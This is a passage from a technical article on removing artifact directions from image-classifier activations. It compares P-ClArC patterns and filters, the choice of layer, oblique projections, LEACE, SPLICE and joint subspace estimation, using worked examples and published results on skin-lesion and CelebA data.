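The standard errors are about one percentage point. The pattern gives the highest poisoned accuracy in every row except ResNet18 with extra brightness. For that exception, *Navigating Neural Space* suggests that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact direction.

ResNet18 with timestamps shows the trade-off most clearly. The pattern raises poisoned accuracy by 19 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by 8. The filters raise poisoned accuracy by at most 6 points and lower clean accuracy by at most 2. The penalty weight doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same for the pattern and the SVM and logistic filters.

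The running example can produce the same trade-off. The class means differ by d = (4, 0) in noise units, and the band-aid adds p = (2.4, 3.2), so their true overlap is 0.6. Suppose the developer estimates v from equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, half of each with a band-aid. The pattern has exactly the same direction as p. But among lesions with a band-aid, and among those without, the difference between the classes raises the variance of the first activation from 1 to 5. The unpenalised filter therefore divides the first entry of p by 5, which gives (0.48, 3.2), and its overlap with d is only 0.15.

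For the head w = (1, 1), with both z and the threshold midway between the clean class means, projecting out the pattern gives the 95% accuracy calculated earlier, both on clean images and on malignant lesions with a band-aid. Projecting out the filter gives 98% on clean images but only 53% on malignant lesions with a band-aid. The filter cancels the class difference as if it were noise, so projecting it out preserves class evidence but also leaves part of the shortcut.

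Real overlap may explain the loss of accuracy from projecting out the pattern in ResNet18, but so could the choice of samples. All the timestamps were on melanomas, so the pattern could include melanoma features even without real overlap.

Filters sometimes reduce clean accuracy more than patterns do. For VGG16 with extra brightness, the SVM filter lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 69%, while the pattern left it at 78% and gave higher poisoned accuracy.

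The results for real band-aids are less clear. In VGG16, the pattern raised poisoned accuracy from 75% to 79% and lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 82%. In EfficientNet-B0, it lowered both by 3 points. Band-aids had little effect on that network before correction, so there was little to improve.

### When the pattern includes class evidence

As an earlier example showed, a pattern includes part of the class direction when the two groups of images differ in diagnosis. To see how much, suppose that benign lesions make up a share q₁ of the images with a band-aid and a share q₀ of the images without one. If d points from the malignant mean to the benign mean and the band-aid adds p to every activation, the difference of means is

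m₁ − m₀ = p + (q₁ − q₀) d

The mean for images without a band-aid is the malignant mean plus q₀d, and the mean for images with one is the malignant mean plus q₁d + p. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the malignant mean and leaves (q₁ − q₀)d + p.

The vectors p = (0, 3) and d = (4, 0) are perpendicular, so their true overlap is 0. If 95% of the images with a band-aid are benign and 50% of the others are, the pattern is (0, 3) + 0.45 × (4, 0) = (1.8, 3), and its overlap with d is 0.51.

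A filter includes less of this error. If the noise has variance 1 and the groups are of equal size, the average variance within the groups is 3.38 along the first activation and 1 along the second. A linear discriminant divides each component of the difference of means by the corresponding variance. This gives (0.53, 3), which has an overlap of about 0.17 with d.

For the head w = (1, 1), projecting out the pattern now overcorrects, so a band-aid lowers the benign score instead of raising it. The classifier then labels only 57% of benign lesions with a band-aid correctly, compared with 93% after projecting out the filter. Projecting out the exact artifact vector would give 98%.

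The error matters most for faint artifacts, because its size depends on the length of d but not on the length of p. If the band-aid added only (0, 0.5), the pattern's overlap with d would be 0.96, and projecting out the pattern would remove almost only class evidence.

This could explain the patterns that failed in EfficientNet-B0. Bareeva and colleagues found band-aids mostly on ordinary moles, but they drew the artifact-free dataset samples from all of ISIC2019. For the paired samples, they used images from the classes associated with each artifact. The same dataset samples gave a reasonable pattern in VGG16, with a score of 0.482 for band-aids, so the size of the error must also depend on how strongly each network represents the band-aid and the classes.

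### Why filters can include class evidence too

Filters are not always safer when the artifact is correlated with the class. The slanted gender direction of Kumar and colleagues is a counterexample. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest samples. Only those samples limit the margin, so if a class feature happens to separate them by their artifact label, giving that feature some weight widens the margin.

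In a four-image example, the first activation represents the class and the second the artifact. The two images with the artifact are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the two without it are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second activation alone separates the groups with a margin of 1. The closest images across the two groups, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in class, so tilting the weights to (0.71, 0.71) increases the margin to 1.41. An SVM would therefore choose this filter, whose overlap with the class direction is 0.71.

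The pattern, (0, 4), is exactly right because each group contains one image from each class. Even with equal class shares, the filter can still be wrong if the artifact is stronger in one class than in the other.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on text classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept. A correct removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. They applied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and projects out its weight vector. One task was to recognise whether a sentence contained a number word, and the unwanted concept was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and fell faster when the task and concept labels were more strongly correlated.

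P-ClArC projects out a single vector per artifact, so it would not usually go that far, and the early rounds are more relevant. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, the removal had increased the classifier's dependence on sentence length, the concept it was meant to ignore. Changing the length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any projection.

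### Choosing better samples

Paired images are the most direct way to correct errors in the pattern. The two groups contain the same lesions, so q₁ equals q₀ and the class term disappears. Pairing also removes most of the sampling error, because each lesion's own contribution cancels and only the variation in the artifact's effect remains. With 100 unpaired images in each group and independent noise of variance 1 in 512 dimensions, the error in the difference of means has a length of about √(512 × 2/100) = 3.2, which is longer than a band-aid vector of length 3.

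Realistic pairs are hard to produce. Bareeva and colleagues used heatmaps to cut artifacts out of ISIC photographs, then blended them into other images. *Navigating Neural Space* used similar automatic masks and describes its evaluation with them as error-prone. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairs as an alternative to training a detector, but warn that the pairs must be varied enough to cover every aspect of the concept.

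If pairs are not available, the developer can take both groups from one class. Delzer and Bender recommend this for both filters and patterns. It also corrects the filter in the four-image example, where the two images of the first class, (1, 1) and (1, −3), differ only in the artifact.

For band-aids in ISIC, the class has to be benign, since no malignant image contains a band-aid. The method assumes that a band-aid would shift malignant activations in the same way. Within the class, images with and without band-aids can also differ in other ways. For example, if doctors use band-aids more often on raised moles, the pattern will include some of the direction for raised moles. This causes collateral damage only if that direction helps to separate the classes.

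The number of images available for the estimate depends on which class is used. In one design by Delzer and Bender, one class in the 800-image training set has 392 images without the artifact and only 8 with it. With the same noise as before, the error would have a length of about 8.1, and the estimated pattern would have a cosine of about 0.35 with a true artifact vector of length 3. In their other design, one class has 200 images with the artifact and 200 without, which would raise the cosine to about 0.80.

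When both classes contain the artifact, balancing uses more of the data. The developer can draw images so that q₁ equals q₀, or calculate the difference of means within each class and average the results. Another option is to add the class label y to the regression that defines the pattern:

a ≈ b + t p + y d

The regression then estimates the artifact's effect and the class difference separately, if the artifact has the same effect in every class. In the example with shares of 95% and 50%, this recovers p = (0, 3).

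Unlike these methods, forcing v to be perpendicular to d would also remove real overlap, and part of the artifact with it.

### When each estimator does more damage

The table compares the pattern with an unpenalised least-squares filter in the running example. The head is w = (1, 1), and both z and the threshold are midway between the clean class means. "Equal" means that half of the images are benign, both with and without a band-aid. "Unequal" means that 95% of the images with a band-aid and 50% of those without one are benign. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever class does worse on images with a band-aid.

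| True overlap | Class shares | Vector | Estimated overlap | Clean accuracy | Worst accuracy with a band-aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Equal | Pattern | 0.60 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.6 | Equal | Filter | 0.15 | 98% | 53% |
| 0 | Unequal | Pattern | 0.51 | 96% | 57% |
| 0 | Unequal | Filter | 0.17 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.6 | Unequal | Pattern | 0.80 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.6 | Unequal | Filter | 0.36 | 97% | 78% |

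The pattern lowers clean accuracy most when the artifact is correlated with the class in the developer's samples, especially if the two directions also overlap in the network. In the fifth row, the projection reverses the head's response to the class, so the classifier gets most clean images wrong. When the class shares are equal, the loss in clean accuracy comes from real overlap between the directions, and the pattern removes the shortcut completely.

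Projecting out the filter lowers accuracy more than projecting out the pattern when cancelling noise tilts the filter towards the class direction. This can happen if the activations have very different scales or if the artifact's strength varies with the class, as in the four-image example. In the table, the filter always gives higher clean accuracy, but in the second row this is partly because it leaves much of the shortcut in place.

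P-ClArC usually works best with a pattern estimated from paired images or from a single class with enough examples. If only badly unbalanced samples are available, a filter may be safer.

The developer has to estimate the overlap using the vector that will be projected out, since a small overlap for the filter is a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by projecting out the pattern. Recalculating the pattern within one class also helps identify the source of a large overlap. In the table's unequal cases, the estimate would fall from 0.51 to 0 and from 0.80 to 0.60, apart from sampling error. The choice of samples caused the part that disappears, while the rest probably comes from the network.

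## Choosing the layer

An artifact such as a band-aid has a different vector at each layer, and P-ClArC can project out any one of them. The choice of layer affects whether a single direction can represent the artifact, how much that direction overlaps with the class directions, and how much non-linear computation follows the correction.

### What a single direction can represent

The early layers of an image network mostly respond to colours and edges, and later layers to objects. *Navigating Neural Space* therefore suggests using early layers for simple concepts and layers near the output for abstract ones such as band-aids.

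Other results partly support this. Pahde and colleagues trained CAVs at several layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 and tested how well each one ranked images with an artifact above images without it. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, CAVs from layers near the output worked and those from early layers failed. However, the network's task was to detect enlarged hearts, and patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers more often, so a CAV from a late layer that partly tracked the diagnosis would also have ranked these images well. Nicolson and colleagues found the opposite trend for dark corners and dark borders in skin photographs, which linear classifiers detected less accurately in later layers.

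The artifact's location may explain some of these differences. An early layer keeps a grid of numbers for each channel, so a band-aid on the left changes different numbers from a band-aid on the right. Suppose an artifact appears in k places equally often and changes a separate set of numbers in each. The average of these changes has a cosine of 1/√k with the change in any one picture. With 16 places the cosine is 0.25, so projecting out the average removes only a sixteenth of the squared length of the change. A timestamp that is always in the same corner doesn't cause this problem, and neither does extra brightness across the whole picture.

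The class direction d can be misleading at an early layer for a similar reason. Suppose the class depends on whether a picture contains a bright spot, which covers 4% of the picture and is equally likely to be anywhere. Averaged over many pictures, the spot becomes a slight, even brightening, so d points towards a uniformly brighter picture. If the artifact also brightens the whole picture evenly, its overlap with d is 1. But projecting out the artifact direction removes only 4% of the squared length of the spot's effect in each picture, and later layers that detect bright spots could still find the spot. Overlap with d predicts the loss of accuracy well only if the layer represents the class evidence along d.

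Correcting at an early layer also leaves more non-linear layers in the head. The gradient that replaces w in the damage formula then varies more between images, so the loss is harder to predict from a few averages.

### Do artifacts and classes merge near the output?

A classifier's last layers need to keep only what helps predict the label. If both a band-aid and a regular lesion predict "benign" in training, a late layer could add the two signals and pass on only the sum. No projection at that layer could then separate the signals, even if their directions were perpendicular earlier in the network.

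This merging is a hypothesis, and its best theoretical support comes from neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse* reports that the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. With two classes and complete collapse, only two points remain, and the difference between them is d. An artifact that moves an activation from one point to the other moves it along d, so its overlap is 1 or −1. With eight classes, the points span at most seven dimensions, and any artifact effect within those dimensions overlaps with the difference between at least one pair of classes.

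Collapse would also make the artifact vector harder to estimate. Benign training images with and without a band-aid would have almost the same activations, so the difference of their means would be mostly noise. A correction at the last layer could therefore fail because the vector is wrong, even if the true overlap is small.

Real networks may not collapse this completely. Collapse describes training images, and new images usually vary more around their class means. A malignant lesion with a band-aid, a combination absent from the ISIC training images, could have features far from its class mean.

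The green-box experiment by Bareeva and colleagues and the "red" and "triangle" vectors of Nicolson and colleagues suggest that features that occur together in training can come to overlap. But the merging hypothesis predicts that the overlap grows from layer to layer, and these results don't show that.

### Layer curves for VGG16

In *Navigating Neural Space*, patterns matched the concept's real effect better than filters at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, so changing layers didn't remove the filters' disadvantage. However, a vector's alignment with the artifact's effect doesn't measure its overlap with the class direction. Where the artifact and class directions have merged, deleting a perfectly aligned vector would harm accuracy the most.

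The same paper also fine-tuned VGG16 with RR-ClArC at each of these layers to correct for timestamps and brightness. At layers near the output, the pattern gave higher accuracy on poisoned images than the filter did. This compares two vectors at the same layer, so it is only weak evidence that late correction is better than early correction.

The paper's main experiments show that late correction can work. They corrected VGG16 after the eleventh convolutional layer for timestamps and brightness, and ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 after the last one. With the pattern, clean accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points in VGG16, but by up to 8 in ResNet18 and 5 in EfficientNet-B0. The larger losses were in the networks corrected closest to the output, as we would expect from merging. But the networks also differ in architecture, so the layer may not be the cause.

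### A search over thirteen positions in ResNet-18

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC itself at different depths, in a reproducibility study published in April 2026. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image collections:

- **Squares:** The class is the brightness of a small square, and the artifact is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** The class is whether a person is smiling, and the artifact is a bold watermark.
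- **CelebA Blond:** The class is blond hair, and the artifact is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17:** The class is whether breast cancer has spread to the tissue in a microscope image, and the artifact is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- **Follicles:** The class is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and the artifact is its size.

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 2% of one class and 98% of the other have the artifact. In the asymmetric version, the shares are 50% and 2%.

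The main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in four groups of test images split by class and artifact. The table shows this average and the accuracy in the worst group, before and after P-ClArC.

| Dataset | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 1.8% | 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% | 12.0% | 63.0% |
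| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9% | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 65.6% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.4% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.1% | 40.6% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.1% | 9.2% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% | 42.1% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 48.1% | 66.7% |

P-ClArC improved every average, but by less than two points on CelebA Blond. These results come from the settings that did best on validation images. The search covered the type of CAV, the class used to estimate it, whether to pool each channel, and the position of the projection, which mattered most.

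Position 0 is the image, and position 1 comes after the first convolution. Positions 4 to 11 follow the network's eight residual blocks, each with two convolutions. Position 12 comes after the average over image locations, just before the final linear layer.

For both versions of Squares, position 1 gave the best test accuracy, which fits the rule that simple artifacts are best removed early. Gender is a much more complex artifact, but the deepest positions did badly on CelebA Blond. In the symmetric version, accuracy was fairly stable across most positions, but it peaked at position 4 and dropped clearly at 1, 11 and 12. In the asymmetric version, it peaked at position 6 and was lowest at 10, 11 and 12.

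The move from 4 to 6 may be partly chance. The smallest group in the CelebA Blond test set has only 165 images, and sampling error in that group alone gives the average a standard error of about one point. Each curve also comes from a single trained network. The weak results at the deepest positions are more convincing because they appear in both versions and at neighbouring positions.

Validation accuracy was much noisier still because the rarest groups had two validation images each. One more correct answer in one of these groups raised the average by 12.5 points. For asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy peaked at position 1 rather than 6, so Delzer and Bender selected a network that did worse on test images.

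The best layer for finding an artifact may also differ from the best layer for removing it. When Delzer and Bender grouped Squares images by which activations had contributed to the network's decision, layer 6 separated dark and bright backgrounds better than layer 12, but P-ClArC worked best at position 1. Pahde and colleagues similarly found that the best layer for identifying images that contain an artifact can differ from the best layer for locating the artifact within them.

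### Why late correction worked in one study and not the other

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in several ways that could change the best layer.

The projection's position determines how much of the network can adapt. Delzer and Bender fine-tuned all the layers after the projection and froze the earlier ones, so almost all of the network's 11 million parameters could change at position 1, but only the 1,026 in the final layer could change at position 12. The drop at the deepest positions could therefore reflect limited retraining as well as a loss of class evidence.

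In another of their experiments, they retrained the final layer on balanced images without any projection, and average accuracy on symmetric Squares rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. The network already classified the retraining images correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the final layer still contained enough evidence about the square.

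The best layer may also depend on the correction method. RR-ClArC penalises the head's gradient only at the training images, so a non-linear head can still respond to an artifact that moves an activation away from those of the training images. P-ClArC uses projection, which doesn't have this weakness. The penalty should therefore be less reliable at early layers, which would favour late correction for RR-ClArC but not for P-ClArC.

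Layer positions are also not directly comparable between networks. A correction after VGG16's eleventh convolution is further from the output than one at position 11 or 12 in ResNet-18, because non-linear layers follow VGG16's convolutions.

The choice of measure could matter too. Poisoned accuracy leaves out losses on clean images. Average group accuracy includes them, but a low score could come from either collateral damage or a shortcut that remains.

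The type of artifact alone does not determine which layer to correct. Brightness is a simple artifact in both studies, yet correction worked after the first convolution in one and after the eleventh in the other. Merging may still explain the poor results on CelebA Blond, especially since both networks had reached 100% accuracy on their training images, where collapse is most likely. Testing this would require freezing the heads and measuring clean and poisoned accuracy separately at every position.

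### Why overlaps at different layers are hard to compare

Nicolson and colleagues show that CAVs for the same artifact at different layers generally don't represent the same change. This makes it less reliable to choose a layer by measuring the overlap at every layer and picking the one where it is smallest.

Let f be the part of the network that turns activations at one layer into activations at a later one. A vector v₁ at the earlier layer is consistent with a vector v₂ at the later layer if, for every activation a,

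f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Adding v₁ at an early layer must always have the same effect as adding v₂ at a later one, but non-linear layers usually prevent this. For example, if f(a) = max(0, a), adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if f is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a function that repeats every time a moves by v₁. To see why, choose a matrix M for which Mv₁ = v₂, and let g(a) = f(a) − Ma. If the vectors are consistent, then g(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ − Ma − v₂ = g(a), so g repeats. A trained network is unlikely to repeat in exactly the direction of a CAV.

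They also tested this on the concept "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They added the early CAV to the early activation, passed the result through the network, and measured how far it was from the late activation plus the late CAV. The error was smaller than for random vectors, but some remained even after they adjusted the late vector to minimise it. They suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept.

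Whether a concept appears to raise or lower a class score can depend on the layer. In a network trained on the synthetic Elements images, moving along the "cross" vector appeared to raise the score for solid red squares at one layer and lower it at the next. Poor detection doesn't explain the reversal, because a linear classifier detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. For rulers in skin photographs, the apparent effect on the malignant score was also opposite at two layers, although their CAVs differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy.

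Such conflicts are a minority. Nicolson and colleagues score agreement from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. The mean score was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet. However, 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

Overlap can change between layers even when the vectors are perfectly consistent. Suppose one layer has v = (1, 0) for the band-aid and d = (0, 1) for the lesion's regularity, and the class score is a₁ + a₂, the sum of the two activations. The next layer turns (a₁, a₂) into (a₁, a₁ + a₂). This changes the band-aid vector to (1, 1) but leaves d at (0, 1), so the overlap rises from 0 to 0.71. With a frozen head, projection removes none of the class response at the earlier layer and half of it at the later one. But the later projection preserves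 the second number minus the first, which is a₂, so a refitted head could recover all the class evidence.

In this example, the whitened overlap would be the same at both layers, because an invertible linear map doesn't change the whitened cosine. A rise in whitened overlap is therefore better evidence of merging than a rise in raw overlap. Measuring it requires many images, though, because whitening involves estimating the covariance of every pair of activations.

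The chance level also changes with depth. If the developer averages each channel over the image, ResNet-18's activations have 64 dimensions at position 5 and 512 at position 10. By the 1/√m rule, random overlaps have standard deviations of 0.125 at position 5 and 0.044 at position 10. An overlap of 0.2 would therefore be unremarkable at position 5 but more than four standard deviations from zero at position 10.

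### A procedure for choosing

Overlap can help explain why a layer works badly, but the choice between layers should be based on measured accuracy. Comparing layers this way is practical with P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender computed each pattern in seconds, and fine-tuning typically took one or two minutes on their small datasets.

1. Choose candidate layers from the whole depth of the network, including early ones if the artifact is a colour, a brightness change or a mark in a fixed place.
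2. Estimate a separate pattern at each layer from paired images or from a single class. On held-out pairs, check how well it matches the change that the artifact causes, and drop layers where the match is poor.
3. Calculate the overlap with each class direction and compare it with a baseline from random splits at the same layer. A large overlap near the output is a warning of collateral damage. At an early layer it may mean little, because d may not describe the evidence that the network uses.
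4. Project at each layer with the head frozen, adjust the threshold, and record each class's accuracy on clean and poisoned images. If fine-tuning is planned, repeat the comparison with it. Retraining the same final layers at every position helps separate the effect of the layer from the effect of extra training.
5. Choose the layer by the same rule as the projection strength, giving priority to the worst group. If several layers are within the margin of error, prefer one whose neighbours also do well, since an isolated peak is more likely to be chance.

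The validation set needs far more than two images per group. For watermarks and timestamps, a developer can insert the artifact into every clean validation image. For gender or follicle size, the developer usually needs more real examples, and without them there may be too little data to choose between layers.

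## Choosing a projection that spares class directions

Even at a well-chosen layer, the artifact vector may still overlap with a class direction. The developer can then change the projection itself. P-ClArC uses v for two jobs. The dot product v·(a − z) measures how much of the artifact an activation contains, and the projection subtracts that amount along v. A second vector u can take over the measuring:

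h(a) = a − v uᵀ(a − z), where u·v = 1

The condition u·v = 1 makes the deletion complete, because adding a multiple of v to an activation raises the measured amount by exactly that multiple. If u = v, the projection is the ordinary perpendicular one. Any other u gives an oblique projection, which moves activations along v onto a surface that is not perpendicular to v.

A developer who wants to spare d can therefore rotate v away from d and project out the rotated vector, or keep v and choose a u that is perpendicular to d. In the running example, d = (1, 0), the band-aid adds p = (0.6, 0.8) and the head has weights w = (1, 1). Rotating v to (0, 1) changes the weights to (1, 0). This keeps the whole class response, but the band-aid still adds 0.6 to the score, out of an original 1.4. The oblique projection keeps v = (0.6, 0.8) and measures with u = (0, 1.25). The weights become

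w − (w·v)u = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0, 1.25) = (1, −0.75)

The band-aid's effect is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the class response is still 1. The table uses the same accuracy calculation as before. The class means are four noise units apart, the band-aid shift has the same length, and z and the threshold are both midway between the clean means.

| Correction | New weights | Class response | Artifact effect | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on malignant lesions with a band-aid |
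|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 92% | under 1% |
| Perpendicular, v = (0.6, 0.8) | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Perpendicular, v rotated to (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 98% | 34% |
| Oblique, v = (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

Rotation gives the best clean accuracy but still misses two thirds of the melanomas with a band-aid. The band-aid makes this network represent a lesion as more regular, and projecting out a vector perpendicular to d cannot remove that part of its effect.

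Rotation works much better if the overlap comes from the choice of samples. In an earlier example, the band-aid added (0, 3), but unequal class shares made the estimated pattern (1.8, 3). Rotating that estimate until it is perpendicular to d gives (0, 1), the true direction of the band-aid's effect.

### Training CAVs to be perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues rotate CAVs by adding a penalty to the regression that defines the pattern. They train the CAVs of many concepts together and minimise

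L = L_CAV + α ‖W_β ⊙ (CCᵀ − I)‖²

L_CAV is the ordinary pattern loss, summed over concepts. The rows of C are the CAVs, so CCᵀ is a table of their cosines, and subtracting the identity matrix I leaves all zeros only if all the CAVs are perpendicular. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry by a weight from W_β, which is β for pairs of concepts that the developer singles out and 1 for all others. The squared norm ‖·‖² then adds up the squares of the weighted entries, so β = 100 makes a pair's penalty 10,000 times as large.

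The parameter α sets the weight of this penalty relative to fidelity to the data. Erogullari and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on a VGG16 trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They judged the CAVs by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the CAV than a random image without it. With α between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the CAVs became perpendicular and AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. With much larger values, AUROC fell sharply because almost any set of perpendicular vectors then minimises the loss.

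AUROC does not reliably show whether projecting out the rotated vector still removes the artifact. Suppose half the lesions in the running example are benign and half the lesions in each class have a band-aid. The true artifact vector (0.6, 0.8) has an AUROC of 96.7%, because differences between the classes spread out the scores along it. The rotated vector (0, 1) avoids this spread and has an AUROC of 98.8%, but projecting it out leaves 43% of the band-aid's effect.

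The penalty also turns both vectors in a pair. If two CAVs have a cosine of 0.6 and turn equally until they are perpendicular, each turns by about 18 degrees. The artifact vector then still has a cosine of 0.32 with the original class direction. A developer should therefore measure the new v's cosine with d, the difference between clean class means, rather than with the class's retrained CAV.

### The timestamp experiment on CelebA

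To test the effect on P-ClArC, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box of varying size at a random position, with a probability of 50% for images with a timestamp and 10% for the rest. A VGG16 trained on these images could use the timestamp as a shortcut, and the timestamp's CAV could also pick up the irrelevant box. The researchers computed patterns for CelebA's 40 attributes, the timestamp and the box, then fine-tuned all 42 for 500 rounds with α = 1 and β = 100.

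The clean test set had neither timestamps nor boxes, and the poisoned one had a timestamp on every face. The uncorrected network did well on clean images and poorly on poisoned ones. Projecting out the ordinary pattern raised accuracy only slightly on poisoned images and lowered it markedly on clean ones. Projecting out the perpendicular version gave good accuracy on both sets. Heatmaps for the ordinary pattern highlighted the box as well as the timestamp, while those for the perpendicular version concentrated on the timestamp.

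This is the most direct evidence that reducing overlap can reduce collateral damage from P-ClArC, but the experiment's design favours rotation. Even if only one face in seven were blond, about 93% of the faces with a timestamp would be blond, compared with 9% of the rest. The ordinary pattern therefore includes a large share of the class direction, whether or not the network represents timestamps and blond hair along similar directions. Because "blond hair" is one of the 40 attributes, the penalty then removes that share. A pattern computed within one class, or from pairs of images with and without a timestamp, might have done just as well, but the experiment tested neither.

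### Joint subspace estimation

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to build filters. Its method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), trains two logistic regressions on the same activations, one to predict the artifact and one to predict the class, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. Without this requirement, a classifier trained to detect grass could use a cow's horns, because cows usually stand on grass.

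A class may occupy several directions, so JSE projects out the class vector it has just found and fits both regressions again, repeating this until no further class vector passes a statistical test. By then the artifact vector should contain little class information. JSE accepts this vector only if it predicts the artifact better than guessing and better than it predicts the class. JSE then projects the vector out and looks for another. At the end, the developer trains a new linear head on what remains.

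JSE assumes that the artifact and class subspaces are perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues also offer a weaker interpretation, in which JSE only has to find perpendicular parts of the two subspaces that still predict their labels well. A layer with hundreds of dimensions may contain such parts.

JSE was tested on three datasets. In the bird photographs, the artifact is the background. In CelebA, the class is blond hair and the artifact is sex. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the class is whether the sentences contradict each other and the artifact is a pair of exclamation marks. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy when class and artifact agreed in 90% of the training examples but were uncorrelated in the test sets. INLP is the iterative nullspace projection that Kumar and colleagues criticised.

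| Dataset | Uncorrected | INLP | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87% / 72% | 82% / 72% | 90% / 88% |
| CelebA | 79% / 55% | 73% / 57% | 85% / 74% |
| MultiNLI | 74% / 50% | 55% / 48% | 80% / 63% |

The weaker result on MultiNLI resembles the effect of rotation when the directions really do overlap. After JSE, the text classifier was right on 91% of examples where class and punctuation agreed in the usual way but on only 69% of the others, so it still relied partly on punctuation. On birds, both figures were about 90%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in the text model.

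Another simulation created real overlap by placing the two directions 75 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.26). JSE then removed a little of the class direction and left a little of the artifact. It still did better than the other removal methods, but this may not hold at a cosine of 0.6. JSE is also weaker with small samples, because its regressions can't reliably distinguish two strongly correlated features.

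### LEACE measures with the filter and subtracts the pattern

Oblique projection leaves v unchanged without assuming that the artifact is perpendicular to it. The best-known version is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It aims to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the artifact better than a constant guess would. *LEACE* proves that it succeeds exactly when the mean activation is the same with and without the artifact.

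One direction of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, replacing each activation with its group's mean never raises a linear predictor's average loss. If both groups have the same mean, this replacement gives every image the same prediction, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

The projection therefore has to send the difference between the two means to zero, and any u with u·v = 1 does that. LEACE chooses the u that moves activations the least on average. For a single artifact vector of length 1, with z at the overall mean, an activation moves a distance of |u·(a − z)|. The mean squared distance is uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Minimising this subject to u·v = 1 gives

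u = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ⁻¹v points in the same direction as the unpenalised least-squares filter, so LEACE measures the artifact with that filter and subtracts along the pattern v. With several artifacts, the general formula whitens the activations, removes the whitened artifact directions by orthogonal projection, and then reverses the whitening.

P-ClArC moves activations by the shortest path to one particular surface, but LEACE also selects the surface, so it can move them less. In the running example, with half of each class wearing a band-aid and noise of variance 1, the mean squared distance moved is 6.4 for P-ClArC and 5.4 for LEACE. LEACE changes the head's weights to (0.76, −0.57), which keeps 76% of the class response instead of 16%.

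LEACE doesn't use the class label, so this benefit is a by-product. It leaves d unchanged only if the whitened overlap vᵀΣ⁻¹d is zero. It also deletes a concept regardless of how strongly the activations encode it. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the concept to erase is an entire second set of activations. Every direction then has some covariance with the concept, so LEACE has to map everything to zero, even though some of those covariances are small.

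### SPLICE adds a constraint for the class

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLICE to protect the class explicitly. Let P be the matrix that multiplies a − z. SPLICE requires

P v = 0 and P d = d

and, among all matrices that satisfy both, picks the one that moves activations the least. They state the constraints in terms of the covariances between the activations and the two labels, which for yes/no labels point along v and d. The solution is

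P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

Here W whitens the activations and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In the whitened space, the columns of U span everything perpendicular to the artifact direction. The columns of V span the class direction and everything perpendicular to both the artifact and class directions.

With one artifact and one class direction, this reduces to choosing

u = Σ⁻¹(v − γd) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹(v − γd)), where γ = vᵀΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

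We choose γ to make u·d equal zero, so a difference between clean class means no longer counts as artifact. The mean squared distance is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of LEACE, where ρ is the whitened overlap. In the running example, ρ is only 0.17, so the distance rises from 5.4 to 5.6, still less than for P-ClArC. The factor would be 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and 50 at ρ = 0.99.

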